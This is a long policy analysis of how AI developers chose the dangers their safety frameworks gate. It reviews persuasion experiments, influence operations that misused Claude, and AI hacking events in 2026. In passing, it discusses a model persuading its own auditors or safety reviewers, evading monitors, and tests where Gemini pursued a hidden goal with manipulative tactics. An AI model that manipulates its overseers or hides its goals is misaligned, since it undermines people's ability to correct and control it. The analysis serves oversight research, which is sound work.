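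The omission has therefore mattered less in practice than it might have. Mowshowitz has come to expect both Anthropic and OpenAI to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and to find a way around the threshold if a model has crossed it but seems harmless. He gives them credit for good recent decisions but would still like them to honor thresholds that seem mistaken, since a commitment is meant to bind a company that is in a hurry. A company that relies on its own judgment about hacking has made no such commitment. Anthropic's argument for listing sabotage also supports Mowshowitz's criticism, because if indirect contributions to catastrophe can put sabotage on the list, they should count for hacking too.

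### AI research automation and its worn-out tests

If developers strictly required risks to be measurable, they might have to drop AI research automation from the list. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low, its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. It judged the survey too small and the questions too coarse, and METR (2026) had previously found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

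METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR took account of Anthropic's planned corrections and no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence. It still thought the argument neglected acceleration short of full automation.

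The task-based tests soon became much less useful. In April, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card. On one task, it sped up a core computing routine 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, which suggests that the score is a noisy measure of research ability. Even a reliable score would show only that a model is very good at this task, which is far from enough to replace a research team.

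According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered gains in ability. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk as low, with less confidence than before.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's partial replacement, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic ran into in past work and has since solved. Anthropic thinks a model scoring about 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, so the scores understate how much of the original set these models could handle. CoBench is closer to real research than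 a speed test is, but diagnosing a known problem is still easier to score than deciding which problem to work on.

The best argument for keeping automated AI research on the list is that a severe enough danger belongs there even when the tests for it are poor. Anthropic argues that such research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Its August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes an extreme case in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in one year. The normal growth in the company's policy example is ninefold.

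This defense fits Anthropic's rules well. Anthropic doesn't include measurability in its criteria, and it treats a lack of early warning as a reason to focus on prevention. Even so, ease of testing affects what it evaluates. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but it is concentrating its evaluations on AI for now, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess".

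The same defense works less well for OpenAI's checklist, which requires a risk to be measurable. OpenAI can reply that it does measure self-improvement, and that it found GPT-6.2 Astra capable enough to rate High. But when OpenAI explained why it gates the category, it described the acceleration as "hard-to-track" and the consequences as "hard-to-predict". In the same passage, it declined to gate replication because the threat model was too immature. If uncertainty about a very severe harm is acceptable for self-improvement, it is hard to see why it should disqualify replication. Excluding nuclear weapons is easier to defend, because the need for fissile material makes the harm less likely regardless of how good the tests are.

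Biology also stayed on the list after its test results stopped being conclusive. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

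Poor measurement therefore seems more likely to keep a risk off a list than to get a listed risk removed. This is partly sensible, since a test that has stopped working is no evidence of safety. But it favors dangers that happened to get tests early, and even that advantage can run out, as it did for replication, which had some of the earliest tests.

### Why the lists ended up alike

Developers might have settled on similar lists because they agree about which dangers are worst, because they can test for the same things, because some safeguards are cheap, or because the law requires it. The table compares these explanations for four dangers. The last column shows how many of the twelve companies discussed earlier have set a threshold. The cost entries are estimates based on how many ordinary customers the safeguards would affect.

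| Danger | Potential severity | Tests | Cost of safeguards | Named in EU code and SB 53 | Companies with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very high | Many, some now too easy | Fairly low | Yes | 9 |
| Cyberattack | Disputed | Many | High | Yes | 8 |
| AI research automation | Very high if progress feeds on itself | Weak | Low until the highest levels | Only in the EU code, as a source of loss of control | 6 |
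| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Mostly secret | Probably low | Yes | 4 |

Biological weapons are no help in choosing between the explanations, because all of them predict a threshold. The other rows are more useful.

Agreement about severity explains why half the companies gate AI research automation even though the tests for it are weak. It doesn't explain why so few gate nuclear weapons, unless the others think physical obstacles make the danger remote. A survey could help by asking specialists who had never read a safety framework to rank a long list of dangers. The companies' agreement would look genuine if the specialists put the same few dangers at the top, but would need another explanation if their rankings varied widely.

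The availability of tests explains well why so few developers have nuclear thresholds, and OpenAI openly requires that a risk be measurable before listing it. The US government could test this explanation by offering every developer a simple pass or fail result on a classified nuclear test. If companies then added nuclear thresholds, the lack of a test had probably been holding them back; otherwise, the physical obstacles to building a weapon probably mattered more to their decision.

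Commercial cost is harder to judge, since no company is likely to give it as the reason for leaving out a danger. Few customers need help with pathogens, and Anthropic reports that it introduced its stronger protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs". Hacking skills are much harder to separate from ordinary programming and defensive security work, so restrictions would affect more paying customers. That could help explain why Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but eight other companies have one, and OpenAI paused some of its own work over hacking.

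At High, the first level, OpenAI requires only protection against theft for self-improvement, which is a lighter burden than one might expect from restrictions on AI research at an AI research company. For cyberattack, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release and against the model's own misbehavior in large-scale internal use. The heavy obligation for self-improvement, a halt to development, applies only at Critical. The idea that companies choose thresholds according to the burden they impose would gain support if companies tended to loosen thresholds just before their models reached them, or if Anthropic added a cyber threshold soon after finding an easy way to tell attackers from defenders.

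The lists can't have originated in these laws, because the first frameworks appeared about two years before California passed SB 53 and the EU published its code. Some of the influence ran from the companies to lawmakers. Anthropic believes the principles behind the companies' voluntary standards helped inform these laws, and it also says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but the order of events is consistent with it. Law could still keep a category on the lists or add new ones. Harmful manipulation is a good test, because the EU code names it and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. In November, OpenAI's voluntary list still had the same three gated categories as before, so the law had not yet added harmful manipulation to them.

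Companies also read one another's documents, which makes it harder to tell why each risk is on a list. Google's current framework links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum's publications. If one company chose a category for good reasons and the others copied it, the result would look like independent agreement.

The most useful evidence would be a record of the risks each company considered and rejected, with dated estimates of their likelihood and damage. Anthropic already makes rough estimates for some threats. If it published its estimates for cyberattack and nuclear weapons alongside those for sabotage, outsiders could see whether severity determined which risks it listed.

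## Why was persuasion dropped, and does the evidence support that?

Persuasion is the only danger that OpenAI has gated and later removed from its framework altogether. The company began tracking it in December 2023, was rating its recent models "medium" for it by early 2025, and removed the category in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (covert campaigns to shape what people believe).

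Persuasion did not even become a Research Category, as replication and nuclear weapons did, though OpenAI said it would keep studying the subject.

Google DeepMind instead added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a post on the company's website, that the threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. Using a model only to write propaganda articles would apparently fall outside the threshold.

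OpenAI returned to the subject in its May 2026 governance framework. Following the EU code, the framework lists harmful manipulation, but it defines no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that many of the risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through tests before release.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion in the 2025 framework, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The first was that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its contribution, OpenAI cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject. The second reason was that persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria for severe risks, though OpenAI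 did not say which criterion it failed.

Mowshowitz could find only one possible reason for dropping persuasion, the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which he traces to Meta. He accepts that a company can leave out a harm if people will be able to notice and fix it. But he objects that a persuasive model could leave people not wanting to fix the harm, and a sufficiently persuasive one could even convince them that it wasn't dangerously persuasive.

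In 2023, OpenAI set its Critical threshold for persuasion at a model able "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. Mowshowitz doubts that any society-wide response could cope with such a model, even with advance warning. He thinks OpenAI judged the category by today's problems, which are mundane and reversible, when a preparedness framework is meant to track a danger before it arrives.

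Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, said that persuasion could be far more dangerous to some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments, than to others. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting risks just as AI systems "seem to be inching up" on them.

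The timing is consistent with Bogen's worry, because OpenAI's models were rated medium for persuasion, the highest rating its old rules allowed for a release. But nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI removed the category for that reason.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. The researcher thought usage rules were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risks from weapons or cyberattacks. Both sides had little evidence about how persuasive the best models were, but there is much more now.

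### How much a conversation changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. It came out in July 2025, and *Science* published it that December. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

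Given only an instruction to be as persuasive as they could, the models moved people's opinions an average of 8.3 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Views about candidates seem harder to shift than views about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted before the 2024 US presidential election, in which 2,306 Americans each talked with a randomly assigned chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). After about six minutes, people who had favored the other candidate moved toward the chatbot's candidate by almost four points out of 100 with one chatbot and about 2.3 with the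 other (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Published accounts disagree about which chatbot did better. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially larger than one would expect from campaign ads.

The researchers found similar effects in Canada and Poland. All the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the results might not apply to real politics.

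Some experiments have found no advantage for chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), some of the 5,198 participants discussed immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a video of a human advocate. The study found no detectable difference between the two effects. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which tailored messages and long conversations worked no better than one basic argument. These findings are a reason to treat the larger numbers with caution, though the first study tested a model from 2024.

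Newer models have since competed directly with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders had an incentive to try hard, because the top performer in most groups won £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.

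| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI also won over 48% of the people who began on the other side of an issue, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

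The contest favored the AI in some ways, because strangers communicated only in writing and nobody could paste in prepared text. The experiments didn't test doctors or old friends, who might be much more persuasive than a champion debater.

Survey answers take no effort to change, so they don't show whether AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the second experiment, about one in five people signed who otherwise would not have.

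Persuasion also increased charitable donations. In one of the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

The petition effects were strongest among people who already supported the cause. The chatbots were mostly getting sympathizers to act, as a political campaign does when it tries to raise turnout. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small acts, so both results are weak evidence about whether a model could get someone to empty a bank account or take part in violence.

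### Facts, falsehoods and manipulation

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, using personal information to tailor messages to each individual added less than one point to AI's persuasive effect, although people have often worried about this kind of tailoring. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

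The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Bad actors with modest resources could do the same, and no developer's release rules would stop them. This is a weakness in any plan to control persuasion by restricting access to the most advanced models, though restrictions might still delay access to whatever advantage the newest models have.

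Of eight strategies, giving lots of facts and evidence was the most effective, producing a shift of 10.6 points. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences, did worse than using no strategy.

The contest with human experts points to the same explanation. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

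That finding gives some support to OpenAI's preference for safeguards outside the model, because a company could limit the length or speed of political replies in its own products. But the limit would annoy people who wanted a thorough answer, and it wouldn't apply to a model that people download and run themselves.

Models are less accurate when they make many claims. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the newer version of GPT-4o focused on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

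Lying doesn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. But listeners don't penalize falsehoods either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Errors can also be more common on one political side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia, although the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

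These results complicate the idea of harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound arguments. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, a third of them wrong, seems to the reader to be using rational persuasion, but it is hard to call the result rational when the reader has no time to check the claims.

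Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested how much the manipulative tactics themselves matter. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers divided them into three groups:

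- a control group read cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI
- a second group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive
- a third group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics

The team measured how often people changed their beliefs or acted as the model urged (efficacy) separately from how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity). It looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was not.

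The extra manipulation usually made little difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot beat the cards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. On finance, the manipulative version did better on only one of four measures. People's beliefs tended to change less when the chatbot appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it attacked outsiders. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because a conversation is already going badly.

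The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the experiment shows only what a conversation adds to biased cards, not the model's full effect. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that their efficacy measure counts honest persuasion along with manipulation. The most important finding for Google's threshold is that a low rate of manipulative tactics does not mean a model is unpersuasive.

### How long the effects last

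Much of the persuasive effect fades within a month. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time. Lin and colleagues also found that the effect on American voters was weaker but still noticeable a month later.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A similar follow-up on charitable giving found no remaining effect from either.

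The researchers registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, which makes the follow-up slightly weaker evidence. Still, a two-point shift so long after one 14-minute chat is surprising. It also rules out the simplest objection, that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

All these figures come from brief contact, but many people talk to chatbots every day. Nobody has measured whether the effects of a hundred conversations add up, level off or shrink as people learn to discount what chatbots tell them. People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot might also find what it says harder to dismiss.

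### What influence operations use AI for

People who run real propaganda campaigns have mostly used AI for purposes other than persuasion. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes nine influence operations whose operators used Claude. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six.

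| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Main uses of Claude | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged documents | Four |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and content in several languages | Three |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh favoring the Awami League | Batches of invented news for video livestreams | Three |
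| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Fake influencers, ghost-written UN testimony and files on critics | Three |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist and profiling his contacts | Two |
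| Kenyan political marketer | Batches of 50 posts that looked spontaneous | One |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

AI let a few people do the work of a newsroom, but most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. It reached the most people where the operators already had a radio station or a television network. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic concluded that Claude was mainly useful for producing large numbers of posts that seemed authentic, since the operator had already decided what the posts should say.

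Only the campaign linked to the Iranian opposition clearly resembled the experiments. Its operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realized they weren't talking to him. People who believe they are talking to someone they trust may be easier to persuade than survey participants, so this small operation is in some ways more worrying than the fake news sites. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

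These cases favor OpenAI's position. The operations didn't depend on unusually persuasive models, so a persuasion threshold would probably not have stopped them. Anthropic also found them through monitoring, in several cases before they had built an audience, because it could watch the operators prepare their material.

These cases also show how monitoring falls short. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from outside investigators and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. The operator in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. One of the Russian media workers spread false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election, but Anthropic acted at least two months after the vote, since the report covers operations disrupted from December onward.

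Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can report only the campaigns it caught. This selection may partly explain their poor reach, since a campaign that hid its methods better or ran on a downloaded model would not be in the report.

### From shifted opinions to severe harm

Getting from these numbers to a catastrophe takes a long chain of assumptions. Suppose a campaign persuaded a tenth of all voters to have one conversation with its chatbot, and each of them moved four points toward its candidate, the larger shift in the American experiment. Average support among all voters would rise by 0.4 points. If the effect then faded as it did in the longest follow-up, less than 0.1 points would remain within a year.

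A shift of 0.4 points could still decide a very close election, especially if it came in the last few days and the other side had nothing similar. The hard part would be getting a tenth of voters to talk politics with a campaign's chatbot. Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

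OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out political disruption, so a stolen election would come closer to qualifying under the 2023 definition by Shevlane and colleagues. Under OpenAI's definition, a stolen election would matter only because of what the winner did afterward. In that sense OpenAI's second reason for dropping persuasion is correct, but mainly because of how the company had already defined harm.

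Fraud could meet OpenAI's definition even if AI had no effect on politics. Scammers would cause $200 billion in losses if they took $1,000 from each of 200 million people. AI could hold that many conversations, but the experiments provide no evidence that it could persuade that many people to hand over that much money.

A model might do more damage by persuading a few people in important positions. It could talk an official into authorizing an attack, or a laboratory employee into skipping a check. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with bad objectives might use persuasion on its auditors. Because one success could be enough, the average effect on thousands of survey participants hardly matters here.

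OpenAI's replacement measures are poorly suited to a model that tries to influence its own overseers. The rules against political campaigning apply to customers, not to the model itself. Monitoring after release would come too late if the model had already persuaded someone to approve the release. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers do cover deception and evading monitors, but a model could also persuade a supervisor with true statements and a good argument.

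### Testing before release

Developers can measure persuasion before release, though it takes more effort than running a set of questions. Google DeepMind used its method for measuring persuasion on Gemini 3 Pro and published results in the model's safety documents. The UK institute's researchers have repeatedly recruited thousands of participants for persuasion studies. If OpenAI had chosen its list by what can be measured, persuasion would belong on it more than AI research automation does.

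The results are harder to interpret because a model's score in one area is a poor predictor of its score in another. Gemini, for example, was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Results also differed between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British adults on British politics could miss a serious problem in another country or on another topic.

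Testers also have to decide whether to measure opinions or actions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting signatures. A model that changed few opinions in a test might therefore still be very good at getting people to act. However, the researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

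Other people can also make a model more persuasive after its release, with better instructions or a program that picks its best replies. Testers would have to try such methods, as they already do when testing for hacking ability. The possibility of later improvements is a reason to leave a margin for error, as Google does for its other thresholds.

The largest gap is the lack of a justified threshold for dangerous persuasion. In biology, developers have an argument that connects a model's skill at fixing failed experiments to a novice's chance of making a weapon. Nobody has a comparable argument that a model becomes catastrophic when it shifts opinion by 15 or 25 points. The anonymous researcher who defended OpenAI was right that the risk is amorphous. The experiments have done little to clarify it, though they have made it harder to claim that there is nothing to measure.

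### Demotion or a gate

A defender of OpenAI's decision can now make a better case than the company made in 2025. One conversation with a chatbot has a modest effect on people's views that mostly fades, and few people will sit through a political argument with a chatbot unless they are paid. Real propagandists have used AI to save labor but have struggled to find an audience. Anyone can make a small open model more persuasive, so withholding an advanced one would achieve little. A limit on persuasive ability would also have to restrict a model's ability to explain things clearly and support them with evidence, which is most of what people want from a chatbot.

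The case for a persuasion threshold depends more on where the ability is heading. AI models already out-argue world champions in writing. If OpenAI had kept its 2023 levels, it would by now have had to decide how close that is to High, which Mowshowitz summarizes as roughly the skill of someone who can change a whole country. Developers can't recall an argument after a million people have heard it. The company that trains a model also decides which positions it will argue for, and no usage rule protects the public from the company itself. A threshold set well above today's models would place no burden on developers until a model reached it.

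On present evidence, OpenAI had good reason to rank mass political persuasion below biological weapons and cyberattack, but much less reason to remove persuasion from its framework entirely. It argued that the risk is poorly understood, yet it gave the same reason for making replication a Research Category. Putting persuasion in that category would at least have committed OpenAI to working out what level of the capability would be dangerous.

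One experiment would help settle whether persuasion needs a threshold. Volunteers would use a chatbot in their ordinary lives for several months, and researchers would randomly choose which chatbots quietly favored one side of an issue. The volunteers would agree beforehand that this might happen and learn the details afterward. If their views were still 15 or 20 points from where they started a year later, and they were voting or spending differently, mass manipulation would deserve a threshold. If months of conversations had no more lasting effect than a single one, OpenAI's reliance on monitoring would look sensible. Comparing several models would also show whether scores from a short test before release predict how much the models persuade people in daily use.

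The second experiment would test whether a model can persuade people in important positions. Professionals would play a safety reviewer or a security officer, with strict instructions about what they must not approve, and a model would try to talk them into approving it. Skilled human persuaders would try the same for comparison. A developer could run this before every major release without harming anyone. If a model regularly succeeded where the human experts failed, there would be a strong case for a gate even if the model's effect on the general public was small.

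## Did the list anticipate the dangers that appeared in 2025 and 2026?

Developers wrote most of their lists before the dangers on them had appeared, but by the end of 2026 there were events to check them against. AI models had found serious security flaws by themselves and acted without permission on real systems, and several US states had accused a chatbot of encouraging delusions. A category worked if it named the danger in advance, a model reached its threshold, and reaching it changed what the company did.

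### Hacking ability at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it on February 24, 2026. It had never done such a review before. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out, without human help, how to exploit them. Anthropic concluded that a general release would also help attackers, so in April it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work.

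The program, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. According to Fortune (2026), roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software got access.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous models, had no cyber threshold because the company had chosen to concentrate on a few other risks. The policy played no formal part in one of the company's most important decisions about such a model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

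The restriction later turned into a system of access levels. In June, Anthropic released its next model in two configurations: Fable 5, for general use, which blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, which lacks the relevant blocks. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. A blogger at ai.rud.is doubts that these limits achieve much while models the blogger considers equally capable, such as GLM-5.3, are available without them.

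OpenAI did have a threshold, called Critical, and acted quickly when Astra came near it. The company told the public about the model the day after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It also moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption protecting it from theft.

By September 1, OpenAI was sure enough to say that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded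 against both.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse more requests for help with attacks. When people tested the models by trying to trick them into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and warned other customers that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

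OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security rules. That is consistent with the framework if those rules counted as the required safeguards, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did.

Oddly, Anthropic had no cyber threshold but was in some ways more cautious than OpenAI, which had one. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, while OpenAI released Astra broadly less than four weeks after its first warning. The comparison isn't a fair test of thresholds, because OpenAI had months longer to develop its safeguards and could learn from Anthropic's experience. OpenAI's threshold also gave outsiders a published definition they could use to judge its actions. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, critics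 could have called the decision reckless but couldn't have pointed to a cyber threshold that it had ignored.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers soon began issuing patches at record rates. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not risen comparably by late September. In early November, experts still had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

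Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and dated it from September, so the rise had apparently been under way for about two months before the agency announced it. This delay is a weakness in any plan that relies on watching attackers instead of testing models, because recognizing a change may take months.

The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack on their own. Security professionals originally built such tools to test their own defenses. According to the NCSC, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers combined the tools with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. One tool was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October.

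The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC had seen them exploit only familiar weaknesses, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect, although future tools might not be.

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a different danger, a model that finds new flaws in well-protected systems. Withholding such a model would not stop an attacker who uses a free one to look for passwords that someone forgot to remove. The cases in Anthropic's September threat report fit the same pattern. They ran from December 2025 to August 2026 and involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its restricted Mythos models. Anthropic thought the greater danger was that AI helps at every stage of an attack, letting attackers move faster and reach more targets with fewer resources.

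Safeguards on commercial models can still help against the resellers, because a company can block requests or close accounts, but they do nothing about downloadable models. The developers were right to list cyberattacks, but their strictest thresholds did not cover the kind of attack that increased first.

Those thresholds may soon matter more. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaws.

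### Biological safeguards and the gap in them

The frameworks have come closest to working as they should in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof of danger, and neither has since released its best models without such protections.

The chemical and biological weapons category affected even Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic wasn't selling to the public. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed its threshold for known weapons of this kind, but it still applied filters that check conversations as they happen and limited who could get an exemption. The model's users were security partners with little reason to ask about pathogens, so the filters interfered little with their work.

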